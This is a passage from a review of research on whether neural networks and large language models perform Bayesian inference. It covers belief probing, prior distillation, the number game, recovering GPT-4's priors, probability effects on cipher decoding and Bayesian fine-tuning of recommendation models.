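To test whether the network uses this belief, Mohammadpour and Franke altered it directly and looked at the network's predictions for the cause and for the remaining effect. For example, if the probability of rain rises from 0.5 to 0.8, the probability of open umbrellas should rise to 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68. Raising or lowering the belief changed both predictions together, in close agreement with Bayes' rule. This is strong evidence that a single internal quantity acts as the network's belief about the cause.

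The task does not test whether a network can weigh evidence by its reliability. Both effects in a context are equally reliable, so counting how many effects indicate each state gives the same result as weighing them. Suppose that one effect matched the cause 90 per cent of the time and the other 70 per cent. If they disagreed, the posterior probability of the state indicated by the more reliable effect would be 0.79, but a system that only counted effects would give 0.5. A network trained on unequal effects might learn to weigh them, but its belief would have to take more than three values.

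### Four claims about a network's probabilities

The findings conflict only if "the network computes probabilities" means the same thing in every study. It can mean that the output matches a posterior, that a probe can decode the posterior from the activity, that the activity encodes the posterior and little else, or that the network uses an internal belief to produce its answers. The evidence for each is different:

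| Study | Output matches the posterior | Posterior is decodable | Irrelevant input is discarded | Altering the belief changes the output correctly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Orhan and Ma | Nearly | Yes, through the three-cue network | Not tested | Not tested |
| Kalburge and Lengyel | Nearly | Fairly well, but poorly in Kalman filtering | Mostly not | Not tested |
| Agarwal and colleagues | Yes, for transformers | Partly, as the amount of uncertainty | Not tested | Not tested |
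| Shai and colleagues | Not the main test | Yes, with a linear probe | Not tested | Not tested |
| Mohammadpour and Franke | Yes, but less exactly in the untrained case | Yes, in two parts | Not tested | Yes |

"Matches the posterior" means two different things in this table. Orhan and Ma's and Kalburge and Lengyel's networks had to output only the posterior mean when estimating a quantity, while the transformers had to output a whole distribution. This may help explain why the posterior was easier to find in the transformers. The transformers' tasks also unfolded over time, so a belief that was useless for the current prediction could be necessary for the next one.

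None of the four claims implies all the others. The copying network contains a decodable posterior but discards nothing. A network could use a belief to produce its answers while keeping many details of the input, and so satisfy the last claim but not the third. A network could satisfy all four without confirming the explicit-Bayes hypothesis, because it might have learned to go from evidence to belief without multiplying a prior by a likelihood.

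The same distinctions apply to recordings from brains. Decoding a posterior from a visual area establishes only the second claim, which might also be true of the eye's light receptors. The third is hard to test because, as Kalburge and Lengyel note, researchers rarely know exactly what input a group of neurons receives or which posterior it should encode. They could test the fourth by stimulating the neurons and checking whether several judgements change together, as the predictions for the cause and the remaining effect did in the small transformers.

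## Networks given Bayesian priors and then fitted to people

The priors in Bayesian models of human learning favour some rules, grammars or programs over others, and are usually richer than the priors the transformers in those experiments acquired. Researchers can give a network such a prior by training it on many tasks sampled from that prior, a method called prior distillation. They can then train the network further on people's answers, so that it departs from the Bayesian model where people do. A guessing game about numbers is the clearest example of both steps.

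### Tenenbaum's number game

In the number game, a hidden computer program accepts some of the numbers from 1 to 100. The player sees a few accepted numbers and judges which others the program would accept. After seeing 60, 80, 10 and 30, people overwhelmingly choose multiples of 10, although "even numbers" and "multiples of 5" also fit all four examples.

Tenenbaum, in *Rules and Similarity in Concept Learning*, explains this preference by the size of each set, the same reasoning that favoured the equal-numbers rule for strings of a's and b's. His model assumes that the examples are random draws from the accepted numbers. There are 10 multiples of 10 up to 100, so under that rule each has a 1 in 10 chance of being drawn. There are 50 even numbers, so under that rule the chance is 1 in 50. For four examples, the ratio of the likelihoods is

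(1/10)⁴ / (1/50)⁴ = 5⁴ = 625

The examples therefore favour "multiples of 10" by 625 to 1 before the priors are applied. If the program accepted every even number, four random examples would all end in 0 only by a strange coincidence.

The same calculation explains why people become more certain as they see more examples. Suppose there are only three possible rules, all equally probable beforehand:

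| Rule | Posterior after 60 | Posterior after 60, 80, 10 and 30 |
|---|---|---|
| Multiples of 10 | 0.59 | 0.94 |
| Multiples of 5 | 0.29 | 0.06 |
| Even numbers | 0.12 | 0.002 |

The posterior predictive probability of another number is the sum of the posteriors of the rules that include it. Only "multiples of 5" includes 55, so the probability of 55 falls from 0.29 to 0.06. All three rules include 20, so its probability stays at 1.

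Tenenbaum's full model has 5,083 hypotheses. A few dozen are mathematical, such as primes, squares and numbers with the same last digit, and together they receive half of the prior probability. The rest are intervals, such as 52 to 60. After the examples 60, 52, 57 and 55, no simple mathematical rule stands out, and the posterior is spread over many similar intervals. The model therefore predicts that acceptance of other numbers will fall gradually with distance from the examples.

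Eight people rated how likely the program was to accept each of 30 test numbers. Their ratings showed both patterns, staying close to all or nothing after the examples 60, 80, 10 and 30, and falling off gradually after 60, 52, 57 and 55. The model explained 91 per cent of the variation in the average ratings, compared with 74 per cent for a version that ignored the sizes of the sets and 47 per cent for one that always chose the smallest fitting set without averaging over the others.

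### Distilling a prior over languages

A computer can check every hypothesis in the number game, but a prior over languages covers infinitely many. McCoy and Griffiths (2025) gave a network such a prior in *Modeling rapid language learning by distilling Bayesian priors into artificial neural networks*. They used formal languages, which are sets of strings defined by a rule. In one example, every string has an A, then one or more Cs, then either an F or a B, as in ACF and ACCB. The prior builds rules at random from a few basic operations, including joining, choosing and repeating, and makes rules with fewer operations more probable.

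The researchers sampled 25,000 languages from this prior. For each language, they made a temporary copy of the network, trained it on 10 to 200 strings and tested it on other strings from the same language. They then adjusted the original network's starting weights so that a new copy would learn that language better.

A network with a single weight shows why this helps. Suppose the ideal weight is 4 for one language and 8 for another, and a little training closes half of the gap between the starting weight and the ideal one. A weight that starts at 0 ends at 2 or 4, which leaves a gap of 2 or 4. A weight that starts at 6 ends at 5 or 7, which leaves a gap of 1. The starting weight acts like the centre of a prior, as in the interpretation of meta-learning as hierarchical Bayes.

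McCoy and Griffiths tested the distilled network on 56 languages it had not been trained on. Yuan Yang and Steven Piantadosi had earlier used the same languages to test a Bayesian learner that explicitly searches for each language's rule. The distilled network needed about as few examples as the Bayesian learner, while a network with the same design but random starting weights needed about ten times as many. The Bayesian learner took between a minute and a week to learn one language, and the distilled network took at most five minutes.

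The Bayesian learner and the distilled network had different priors, so this was not a comparison between a Bayesian model and its own distilled copy. When McCoy and Griffiths sampled 10,000 languages from Yang and Piantadosi's prior, 94 per cent contained only one string, and a network would learn very little from these. They therefore chose other basic operations for the distillation. The Bayesian learner did worse with these operations, so they reported its results with the original ones.

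To check that the network had acquired the intended prior, the researchers left out one operation at a time. A network distilled without the operation for repetition needed more examples to learn languages that require it. A network distilled without the operation for matching separate parts of a string was worse at languages that require both operations. These results are good evidence that the choice of prior affects how the network learns formal languages.

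### From formal languages to English

The researchers then trained the distilled network on 8.6 million words that English-speaking parents had said to their children, far too many for Yang and Piantadosi's learner. They measured how well it predicted the next word using perplexity. A perplexity of 20 means that the network's predictions are as uncertain, on average, as a choice among 20 equally probable words. The distilled network reached 19.66 and the ordinary one 19.75, a statistically reliable difference of less than half of one per cent.

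A prior should matter more when there is less data. In McCoy and Griffiths's 2023 preprint, distillation helped most for a small network trained on one thirty-second of the text, lowering its perplexity from 57.4 to 51.2. The distilled network was also usually better at sentences with several nested or repeated phrases, such as "the book on the chair in the room by the kitchen is blue".

The effects on English were harder to trace to particular parts of the prior. Parents often repeat themselves, and the distilled network was better than the ordinary one at using a sentence to predict its repetition. The researchers had expected this advantage to come from the operation for matching parts of a string, but it was just as large without that operation. They concluded that distillation reliably transfers a prior to tasks like the training tasks, and has less predictable effects on other tasks.

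*Does distilling Bayesian priors into language models support rapid language learning?*, a comment on the paper, denies that the simulations show rapid learning of English. The tiny difference on the full text supports this objection. The results on formal languages are much stronger evidence that distillation speeds up learning.

### Do good starting weights amount to a prior?

Tarshish and colleagues (2026), in *Comment on "Modeling rapid language learning by distilling Bayesian priors into artificial neural networks"*, object that the method only gives the network a good starting point. When the network learns a new language, it minimises the ordinary prediction error, which does not penalise improbable rules. A network that keeps training on the same ten strings can therefore move further from its starting point, whereas a Bayesian learner's posterior depends on its prior and its data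 and does not change if the learner spends longer calculating.

Well and colleagues tested this by training one of the published networks for about 55 passes through the data instead of the original 6 to 15. Its predictions of new strings often got worse, especially in languages with many different strings. The decline was much smaller in languages where most test strings had already appeared in training, so that memorising was enough. The number of passes is therefore part of whatever prior the network has, just as early stopping can act like a Gaussian prior on the weights.

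They also criticised the original test, which considered only the 25 most probable strings of each language. In one language, every string has some number of a's followed by the same number of b's. After training on 1,000 strings, the network scored perfectly on the original test, but it predicted the end of a string correctly only up to 38 a's, while the rule the Bayesian learner found works for any number.

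About one in five million strings in this language has more than 38 a's, and most people would also lose count, so this failure alone would hardly affect a model of human behaviour. However, the network's average prediction error was also higher than the Bayesian learner's when each string was weighted by its probability, so its predictions of common strings were imperfect too.

Goodale, Mascarenhas and Lakretz (2025), in *Meta-Learning Neural Mechanisms rather than Bayesian Priors*, argue that the network succeeds because it acquires useful mechanisms, such as counters, rather than a preference for simple rules. The language ab, abab, ababab is arguably simpler than ab, aabb, aaabbb, but only the second requires counting. If they are right, a network should benefit more from training on languages that require many mechanisms than from training on simple ones.

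A mechanism of this kind can still create an inductive bias, because a network that already contains a counter will learn counting rules from fewer examples. The experiments that removed operations show that this bias is related to the one in the Bayesian model, but the failures on long strings show that the two are not identical.

### Tuning a distilled network on human answers

*More accurate behavioral predictions with hybrid Bayesian-connectionist models* (Lake, Jagadish and Jiang, 2026) uses a form of distillation that avoids overtraining on a new task. The network receives the examples as part of its input and its weights stay fixed, as in the prior-data fitted networks of Müller and colleagues. *Distilling Symbolic Priors for Concept Learning into Neural Networks* (Marinescu, McCoy and Griffiths) had already shown that distillation could give a network the biases that let people learn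 concepts quickly. Lake and colleagues added a second stage in which the network learns from people's answers. They call the whole method Bayesian distillation with behavioural tuning.

For the number game, they first generated 100,000 artificial rounds. In each round, a program drew a rule from Tenenbaum's prior and some examples from the rule, and the network had to predict whether other numbers fit the rule. On sets of examples kept back for testing, the distilled network's answers correlated with those of the Bayesian model at r = 0.997.

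The human data came from an earlier study in which people gave yes-or-no answers about 255 sets of examples. Lake and colleagues tuned the network on 178 of these sets and used another 26 to decide which stage of the tuning to keep. They tested it on the remaining 51, comparing its predictions with the proportion of people who said "yes" to each number from 1 to 100:

| Model | Correlation with people | Typical error |
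|---|---|---|
| Bayesian model | 0.66 | 0.302 |
| Bayesian model with a fitted prior | 0.67 | 0.301 |
| Bayesian model with a fitted prior and likelihoods | 0.78 | 0.166 |
| Network with distillation only | 0.65 | 0.307 |
| Network with human data only | 0.54 | 0.221 |
| Network with distillation and human data | 0.81 | 0.153 |

The typical error is the root mean square of the differences. A value of 0.302 means that the Bayesian model was typically wrong by about 30 percentage points, and the tuned network's error was half that. The network trained only on human data had the lowest correlation, but its typical error was smaller than the Bayesian model's. Correlation is not lowered when predictions are too high or too extreme overall, and even a network that has learned little about numbers can learn how often people say "yes".

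### A Bayesian model that is also a network

Lake and colleagues could fit the Bayesian model to people because it has the form of a network with one hidden layer. Each hidden unit represents a rule. Its weights are the logarithms of the likelihoods, and its offset is the logarithm of the prior. After the examples 60, 80, 10 and 30, the weights contribute 4 × ln(1/10) = −9.21 to the unit for "multiples of 10" and 4 × ln(1/50) = −15.65 to the unit for "even numbers". The difference, 6.44, is the natural logarithm of 625, the ratio of the two likelihoods. Adding each unit's offset, exponentiating the totals and dividing by the sum of the exponentials gives the posterior.

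Fitting only the prior, with a separate probability for each of the 5,084 hypotheses in this version of the Bayesian model, hardly helped. The model improved greatly once the researchers also let the likelihood of every number under every rule vary freely. With both fitted, it achieved about four fifths of the tuned network's improvement over the original model in log-likelihood, which measures how probable a model makes people's actual answers.

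Most of the improvement therefore didn't require abandoning Bayes' rule. But the fitted model has 518,569 adjustable parameters, and a unit that initially represented multiples of 6 may no longer do so. Calling this model Bayesian explains little about why people answer as they do, much as Wald's theorem makes "Bayesian for some prior" a weak claim. Most other Bayesian models of cognition cannot be fitted this way because they have too many hypotheses.

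### Which rules people prefer

Given the examples 66 and 78, the original Bayesian model favours "multiples of 6" more strongly than people do. Up to 100, there are only 16 multiples of 6 but 50 even numbers, so with equal priors the likelihood favours "multiples of 6" by (50/16)², or about 10 to 1. The model gives "multiples of 6" a posterior of 0.53 and "even numbers" 0.05. People mostly overlook multiples of 6 or find them unconvincing, and the tuned network's answers are consistent with a weight of 0.46 on "even numbers".

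A prior ten times higher for even numbers would make the two rules about equally probable for this pair. But the tuned network's answers also gave some weight to "ending in 6", which excludes 78. No prior can reproduce this in the original model, which assigns a likelihood of zero to any rule that excludes one of the examples. People may be influenced by a rule that fits only one of the examples, which would help explain why fitting the prior alone achieved so little.

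Given the numbers 8, 80 and 48, the Bayesian model assigns a posterior probability of 0.89 to multiples of 8. The tuned network's answers look like a mixture of hypotheses, with weights of 0.26 on multiples of 8, 0.24 on numbers ending in 8 and 0.17 on even numbers. People also accepted the other numbers in the eighties, which neither model predicted.

These weights come from finding the mixture of Tenenbaum's rules that best reproduces the network's answers, which does not establish that the network represents those rules. In a test on the distilled network, the method correctly identified 97 per cent of the mathematical rules. However, it can only find rules that were in the original model, so if people use a rule nobody has thought of, the method will describe it as a mixture of familiar ones.

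### Logical rules and learning over time

Lake and colleagues applied the same method to three other tasks. They compared models by log-likelihood, where values closer to zero mean a better fit. The tasks had different amounts of data, so values are comparable only within a column.

| Model | Number game | Logical rules | Two-category learning | Instructions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bayesian model | −31,332.6 | −79,023.3 | −5,554.4 | not calculated |
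| Distillation only | −31,435.7 | −77,249.9 | −5,601.1 | −466.4 |
| Human data only | −31,465.2 | −106,926.3 | −5,924.7 | −1,653.6 |
| Distillation and human data | −28,157.9 | −69,423.8 | −5,260.8 | −343.6 |

In the logical-rule task, people saw sets of one to five coloured shapes and learned from feedback which ones were "wudsy". The 108 rules included "blue or a circle" and "the largest blue object in the set". People were right 78 per cent of the time, while always answering "no" would have been right 56 per cent of the time. When the rule was "the largest blue object", some people also accepted a blue object that was not the largest. The tuned network did the same, and in general its answers corresponded to simpler rules than they had before tuning.

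Tuning improved the log-likelihood by 7,826 points, but it raised the correlation with people's answers on the last eight sets only from 0.87 to 0.88. Most of the rules in the test had also appeared in the tuning data, although with different examples. Tuning still improved the predictions by at least 482 points in each of five runs on 11 rules that were not in the tuning data, so the network had learned something more general than people's answers to particular rules.

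The two-category task comes from a 1961 study by Roger Shepard and two colleagues. People sort eight objects, which vary in shape, colour and size, into two categories. Some sorting rules depend on a single feature, such as "yellow objects belong to category 1", while others require a combination of features or have exceptions. The human data came from 48 people aged 18 to 21 and 48 aged 60 to 87, who repeated the sorting over six blocks of trials.

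The distilled network could not represent improvement between blocks or differences between age groups, so Lake and colleagues gave it the block number and the age group during tuning. It then reproduced the shape of the learning curves and the lower accuracy of the older group, but it was too accurate overall, scoring 87 per cent for the younger group and 78 per cent for the older one, compared with the participants' 79 and 66 per cent. The network describes an effect of age without explaining it, because the researchers supplied age as an input.

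A network tuned on a study of the same task from six years earlier predicted these people almost as well (−5,331.1) as one tuned on other participants in the same study (−5,298.7). A network trained by distillation alone scored −5,565.7. The successful prediction across studies is stronger evidence than a good fit within one study, because the two experiments had different instructions, participants and ways of presenting the objects.

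### Lake and Baroni's invented instructions

The last task comes from *Human-like systematic generalization through a meta-learning neural network* (2023), in which Brenden Lake and Marco Baroni tested people and networks on a small invented language. Some words stand for coloured circles, such as "dax" for red and "zup" for yellow. Others, such as "fep" and "blicket", are functions. "Dax fep" means red, red, red, and "dax blicket zup" means red, yellow, red. Someone who has learned the rule for "blicket" should know that "zup blicket dax" means yellow, red, yellow, even if they have never seen that instruction.

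Jerry Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn had argued in 1988 that traditional neural networks lacked this kind of compositionality and so could not adequately model the mind. According to Griffiths and colleagues, later work showed that neither new network designs nor perfectly systematic training data solved the problem alone. Lake and Baroni's solution was meta-learning. They trained a transformer on many small languages, each with its own words and rules, so that it had to work out each new language's rules from a few examples.

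After studying 14 instructions, people gave the answer required by the rules 80.7 per cent of the time. In about a quarter of their mistakes, they translated each word into exactly one circle, as if function words were colours too. One function reverses the order of the words around it, and people kept the original order in about a quarter of the mistakes involving this function. Lake and Baroni designed these kinds of mistakes into their network's training by hand so that it would make them too.

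Lake and colleagues instead distilled a prior over correct rule systems, then tuned the network on 166 new participants who had learned eight other languages. It predicted the original participants slightly better than the hand-designed network (log-likelihood −343.6 against −349.2), but its mistakes occurred in different proportions from people's. Translating each word into one circle accounted for 44 per cent of its errors and 24 per cent of people's. Among errors with the reversing function, keeping the original order accounted for 7 per cent of the network's and 23 per cent of people's.

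The researchers did not calculate the Bayesian model's answers for this task, so it has no entry. They used the distilled network as an approximation, which is reasonable because the distilled network closely matched the Bayesian model in the number game. However, any flaw in the distillation could be mistaken for a flaw in the Bayesian model.

### How much the Bayesian prior contributes

In all four tasks, the network trained only on human data had the worst log-likelihood. This shows that networks can benefit from structured priors when human data are scarce, but not that people have those particular priors, because distillation also teaches the network about the task itself. A network trained only on people's answers to 178 sets of numbers has to learn from them that 60 is even, so any prior that taught it some arithmetic might help.

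Researchers could separate these benefits by distilling several rival priors into identical networks and tuning each network on the same human data. If the prior matters only because it helps the network learn the task, the tuned networks should predict people's behaviour about equally well. Lake and colleagues propose such comparisons but have not yet made them. In informal experiments, they found that broad priors with little noise worked best as a starting point. The best prior to start from may therefore differ from the one that best describes people.

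The benefit should also shrink as human data accumulate, because with enough data a network can learn people's inductive biases from their answers alone. Lake and colleagues cite a 2021 study that trained a network directly on people's answers to thousands of choices between gambles. The network outperformed earlier models without any distillation.

The departures from the Bayesian models are better evidence about people than the size of the improvement, because the departures are similar across tasks. In the number game, people favoured even numbers and last digits over less familiar multiples. They favoured rules with fewer parts in the logic task and rules about a single feature in the two-category task. All three original models contained simple rules, which suggests that people rely on such rules more than the modellers assumed. Limited memory or attention could also produce this pattern,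 and tuning on people's final answers cannot distinguish those causes from a stronger prior for simplicity.

None of this work explains how people acquire their priors. McCoy and Griffiths's network learns from 25,000 formal languages before starting on English, which no child does, and they say that they use meta-learning only as a tool for building a model with a chosen bias. They do not claim that people's biases arise through meta-learning or take the form of initial connection weights. Lake and colleagues likewise deny that children begin near a Bayesian solution and then drift away from it. To model development, they suggest distilling some plausible innate structure into a network and then training it on video from cameras worn by children, rather than on adults' answers.

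## Whether large language models reason like people

Large language models get their expectations from text, most of it written by people, rather than from a prior chosen by a modeller. They can also take many psychological tests devised for people, with almost the same wording. Companies often keep the weights and training data of the leading models secret, so researchers have to learn about these models from their answers, as psychologists do with people. In *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models*, Ku, Campbell and colleagues (2025) recommend borrowing psychologists' methods, including Bayesian observer models. To use one, a researcher assumes that the language model's answers come from Bayesian inference, then works backwards to the prior that would produce them.

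### Recovering GPT-4's priors

In 2006, Griffiths and Tenenbaum had students predict several everyday quantities besides life spans. In 2024, Griffiths and three co-authors put eight such questions to GPT-4, a language model that OpenAI released in 2023. Ku and colleagues cite this experiment as an example of the method. For one question, GPT-4 had to predict the total baking time of a cake that had already been in the oven for a given number of minutes, using every whole number from 10 to 70. It was told to give intuitions, not complicated calculations.

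The observer model assumes that a visitor is equally likely to walk in at any moment of the baking. If the total time is T, the likelihood of finding the cake at t minutes is then 1/T, provided T is at least t. For cakes, the prior that fitted GPT-4's answers best was an Erlang distribution, which rises to a peak and then tails off:

P(T) ∝ T × e^(−T/β), with β = 18.09 minutes

Multiplying by the likelihood cancels the T, so the posterior is proportional to e^(−T/β) for T ≥ t. The researchers took GPT-4's answer to be the posterior median, which the true total has an even chance of exceeding. The median is t + β ln 2, or t + 12.5 minutes. A cake that has baked for 30 minutes should therefore need about 42.5 minutes in total, and one that has baked for 60 should need about 72.5.

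The patterns differed for other quantities. For films' box-office takings, the best prior was a power law, T^(−1.2), which gives a predicted total of 2^(1/1.2), or 1.78, times the current figure. The prediction for a film that has taken $40 million is therefore about $71 million. For life spans, the best prior was a Gaussian with a mean of 78.9 years and a standard deviation of 9.5, which gives a prediction of about 78 for someone aged 18 and 88 for someone aged 83. The recovered priors were similar to people's.

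As with human data, the prior recovered from GPT-4's answers depends on how the modeller assumes a posterior becomes an answer. If the answers were posterior means, the same 12.5 minutes would imply a β of 12.5, and the average baking time under the prior would be 25 minutes instead of 36.

Ku and colleagues describe a second way to recover priors, called iterated learning, in which each answer supplies the evidence for the next question. If every answer is a random draw from the posterior, the answers eventually follow the prior. Zhu and Griffiths used this method in 2024 to study language models' priors about causes, probabilities and the arrival of superhuman AI.

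GPT-4's predictions could resemble people's because of the text it was trained on. Recipes, obituaries and box-office reports are common on the internet, and the 2006 study is probably there too. Remembering the study would not be enough, because it covered only a few values of each quantity and GPT-4 answered for dozens. But a model that had learned typical baking times could also learn to add about 12 minutes to the time given, without inferring anything from a prior.

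People, like language models, learn about baking times from recipes, so the source of the knowledge doesn't distinguish them. A better test would change the prior. The question could specify that all cakes in an invented country take between 60 and 80 minutes, with all times in that range equally common. For a cake that has been baking for 30 minutes, the posterior median is then √(60 × 80), or about 69 minutes, while the habit of adding 12.5 still gives 42.5. Maloney and Mamassian proposed this transfer test for people.

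### When probable answers displace correct ones

Training on text can also affect answers that should not depend on probability. In *Embers of Autoregression*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023) predicted this effect from the fact that language models are trained to predict the next word. They tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on eleven tasks, including decoding a cipher that shifts every letter a fixed number of places along the alphabet.

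Bayes' rule gives the probability of each candidate answer as

P(answer | input) ∝ P(input | answer) × P(answer)

An exact decoder gives the correct sentence a likelihood of 1 and every other sentence 0, so the prior P(answer) makes no difference. An inexact decoder might favour the correct sentence over a rival by only 100 to 1. If the rival's prior probability as English text is 1,000 times that of the correct sentence, the posterior odds favour the rival by 10 to 1.

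GPT-4 decoded 51 per cent of ciphers correctly when the answer was a probable sentence and 13 per cent when it was an improbable string of words. It reversed the order of a list of words correctly 97 per cent of the time when the answer was probable and 53 per cent when it was improbable. Ku and colleagues report that GPT-4 counted letters correctly 97 per cent of the time when there were 30, but only 17 per cent when there were 29, presumably because the number 30 is more common in text.

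The familiarity of the task mattered too. Ciphers that shift letters by 13 places are over 100 times as common online as those that shift them by 12. In one example, GPT-4 decoded a sentence correctly with a shift of 13, but with a shift of 12 it produced an unrelated remark about the apocalypse. It also correctly multiplied 328 by 9/5 and added 32, the formula for converting Celsius to Fahrenheit, but failed when asked to multiply by 7/5 and add 31.

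A person who counts carefully has no reason to do better with 30 letters than with 29. McCoy and colleagues concluded that researchers should treat language models as a distinct kind of system rather than evaluate them as if they were human. Their Bayesian analysis used a prior over text, not over the world, so it predicted GPT-4's mistakes well even though they were unlike people's.

Models that reason before answering show the effect less. In *When a language model is optimized for reasoning*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024) repeated some of the tests on o1-preview, a model that OpenAI trained to work through problems step by step and released in September 2024. Its scores on common and rare versions of a task were usually similar. It scored 100 per cent when forming acronyms from the first letter of each word and 99.9 per cent when using the second letter. But its accuracy on ciphers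 still ranged from 47 per cent for the least probable answers to 92 per cent for the most probable.

High scores can hide the remaining effect of how common a task is. When the researchers made sorting harder by using only words that begin with "i", o1-preview did better at alphabetical order than at reverse alphabetical order. It also generated far more reasoning text for rare ciphers and acronyms than for common ones, though it was about equally accurate on both.

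*Towards Contamination Resistant Benchmarks* (2025) reports a similar pattern for GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024. The model decoded every ordinary message with the popular shift of 3, but 80 per cent with a shift of 6 and 68 per cent with a shift of 9. No one seems to have published a repeat of the original tests on 2026 models. Simple ciphers may now be too easy to be informative, so a repeat would need harder versions, like the lists of words beginning with "i".

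### Combining text and images

*Emergent Bayesian Behaviour and Optimal Cue Combination in LLMs* (Ma, Wang and Fountas, 2025) adapted experiments on human perception to study inference without relying on familiar text. Nine language models, including GPT-5 Mini, GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Llama-4 Maverick, estimated four quantities: the position of a marker on a line, the ratio of two line lengths, the straight-line distance between the ends of a winding path, and the duration of a conversation from its transcript. The first three tasks came as text, an image, or both. The researchers switched off extended reasoning where possible and set it to the lowest level for GPT-5 Mini, which didn't allow it to be switched off.

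The researchers gave each model its recent trials and answers along with the new question, so it could learn which values to expect. They fitted three main types of observer to the answers: a straight line, a Bayesian observer with a fixed prior, and a Bayesian observer that updates its estimate after every trial, as in the Kalman filtering task that Kalburge and Lengyel gave their networks.

A good fit by the fixed-prior observer is weak evidence on its own that a prior was used, because a straight line can give the same answers without one. The researchers therefore changed the conditions and checked whether the fitted weight on the prior shifted in the expected direction.

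They made five changes, each of which should increase the model's weight on the prior. They blurred the images by a constant amount, blurred them more and more over the trials, gave the model a longer history of trials, gave it the range of earlier values, and told it that the data were noisy. For each change, a model scored +1 if its weight on the prior rose or stayed the same and −1 if it fell. It scored 0 if the weight exceeded 0.9, because it was then almost ignoring the stimulus. The Bayesian consistency score is the total over the five changes in each of three tasks, so it could range from −15 to 15.

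More accurate models generally had higher consistency scores, but two of the less accurate ones, Gemma 3 4B and Phi 4 Multimodal, also scored reasonably well. The score is a rough measure because a tiny change in weight earns as much credit as a large one. The message about noise also included the instruction to "behave like a Bayesian observer", so part of the score may reflect how well a model follows instructions.

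GPT-5 Mini showed most clearly that an accurate model can still combine cues poorly. It was nearly perfect at judging path distances from text but much worse from images, and when it had both, it gave the image too much weight. If the errors had a standard deviation of 1 from text and 10 from images, the best weight for the image would be about 0.01. A weight of 0.2 would give the combined estimate a standard deviation of about 2.2, more than twice that of the text alone. Ernst and Banks's participants, by contrast, shifted their weights towards touch as the image got worse.

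Several models gave blurred images less weight when judging line lengths. When Llama-4 Maverick had both text and images, its estimates were more accurate than an inverse-variance weighted average of its text-only and image-only estimates. This is possible because a model that has both inputs at once can use one to interpret the other, whereas averaging only combines two finished estimates.

Newer models can still do much worse than people on visual tasks. *An Exam for Active Observers* (2026) describes 17 such tasks, including counting the separate regions in a picture. Three people averaged 96.1 per cent, while GPT-5.5 solved 10.6 per cent and Claude Fable 5 solved 3.5 per cent, both at their highest effort settings. A model that processes images so differently may not have the same kind of sensory noise as a person, even if a Bayesian observer model fits the behaviour of both.

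### Training a language model to imitate a Bayesian reasoner

A language model that does not update its beliefs properly can learn to do so from examples. Qiu, Sha and colleagues (2025), in *Bayesian Teaching Enables Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models*, tested this with a simulated travel agency. In each of five rounds with the same customer, the model recommended one of three flights, then found out which one the customer preferred. The flights differed in departure time, duration, number of stops and price. Each of the 624 possible customers had fixed preferences that the model had to infer.

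The researchers compared the models with a program they called the Bayesian Assistant, which starts by giving all 624 possible customers equal probability. Each choice either fits a given customer's preferences or does not, so the program updates by eliminating the customers whose preferences don't fit. It then recommends a flight based on all the customers that remain.

The Bayesian Assistant's accuracy rose from 58 per cent after one round to 81 per cent after five. People who took the assistant's role improved from 39 to 47 per cent. Gemma 2, a Google model with 9 billion weights, stayed at 37 per cent, barely above the 33 per cent expected from guessing. Gemini 1.5 Pro improved from 45 to 51 per cent. Asking the models to reason step by step, or giving them 30 rounds, made no meaningful difference.

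Qiu and colleagues then trained three of the smaller models in two ways. One version of each learned from the customers' true choices. The other learned from the Bayesian Assistant's recommendations, which were often wrong in early rounds. These are the final accuracies for Gemma 2:

| Training | Flights | Hotels | Web shopping |
|---|---|---|---|
| None beyond the original | 37% | 37% | 54% |
| Customers' true choices | 61% | 53% | 61% |
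| Bayesian Assistant's recommendations | 76% | 66% | 73% |

The extra training covered only flights, so the other two columns measure transfer. The hotel task had the same structure as the flight task, but the shopping task was much less similar, with real product descriptions and goals such as a machine-washable shirt in a particular size. Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 showed the same order in all three tasks. Training on flights helped with shopping, but training directly on shopping data helped more.

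The Bayesian Assistant is a better teacher than one that always gives the customer's true choice, even though the Assistant makes mistakes. According to the earlier result on cross-entropy, training on true choices should also lead to the posterior predictive if there are enough examples, but true choices are noisier. Suppose the evidence leaves a 60 per cent chance that the customer wants the first flight and a 40 per cent chance of the second. The Bayesian Assistant always recommends the first. Among the true choices of ten such customers, the second flight will come out ahead about one time in six. With only ten interactions per customer in training, this difference could matter a great deal.

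The researchers also tested the models on the preferences of 500 real people. The original models did well from the start, probably because they already predicted that people would want cheap flights, but they did not improve over the rounds. The models trained on Bayesian recommendations improved and outperformed the Bayesian Assistant, which had trouble with people whose choices contradicted their stated preferences.

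Bayesian training made these models less like people in one respect, since the trained Gemma 2 reached 76 per cent accuracy while people who played the assistant reached 47. Qiu and colleagues say they were not trying to reproduce human behaviour. Their result shows that a language model can acquire an approximately Bayesian skill, but it is not evidence that people acquire theirs in the same way.

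### Inside the Bayesian-trained model

*Bayesian Fine-tuning Yields Language Models that are as Bayesian as their Beliefs Allow* (Tsvilodub, Waldis and colleagues, 2026) examined the internals of the same trained models. The version of Gemma 2 trained on Bayesian recommendations agreed with the Bayesian Assistant 84 per cent of the time, compared with 69 per cent for the version trained on true choices. Its mistakes were also more sensible. When it was wrong, it gave the Assistant's second choice an average probability of 52 per cent and its last choice 17 per cent.

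Linear probes could read beliefs about the customer from the middle layers of both versions. To test whether the models used these beliefs, the researchers inserted an activity pattern representing a particular preference, such as for low prices, and checked whether the recommendation changed or stayed the same as it should. The Bayesian-trained version got this right 77 per cent of the time, compared with 52 per cent, close to chance, for the other version. The other version therefore held information about the customer that it hardly used in its recommendations.

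The researchers also put the decoded beliefs into the exact formula for the best recommendation. For the Bayesian-trained model, the results agreed with the Bayesian Assistant 86 per cent of the time, barely more than the model's own recommendations did. For the other version, using the formula raised agreement from 69 to 78 per cent. Bayesian training had therefore improved both the model's beliefs and how it used them.

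Changing activity at a single word and layer had no effect, although it did in the small transformers that tracked a common cause. The belief seems to be spread over many words and layers. Tsvilodub and colleagues conclude that the model is not a "genuine Bayesian decision maker", although it behaves almost like one.

### Incoherent probabilities

Researchers can also compare language models with people by asking for probabilities directly. The probabilities of rain and no rain must add up to 1, so answering 0.6 for one and 0.5 for the other is incoherent. Ku and colleagues report that in 2024 Zhu and Griffiths tested GPT-4 on groups of related events and found that its answers broke such rules systematically, in much the same way as people's do.

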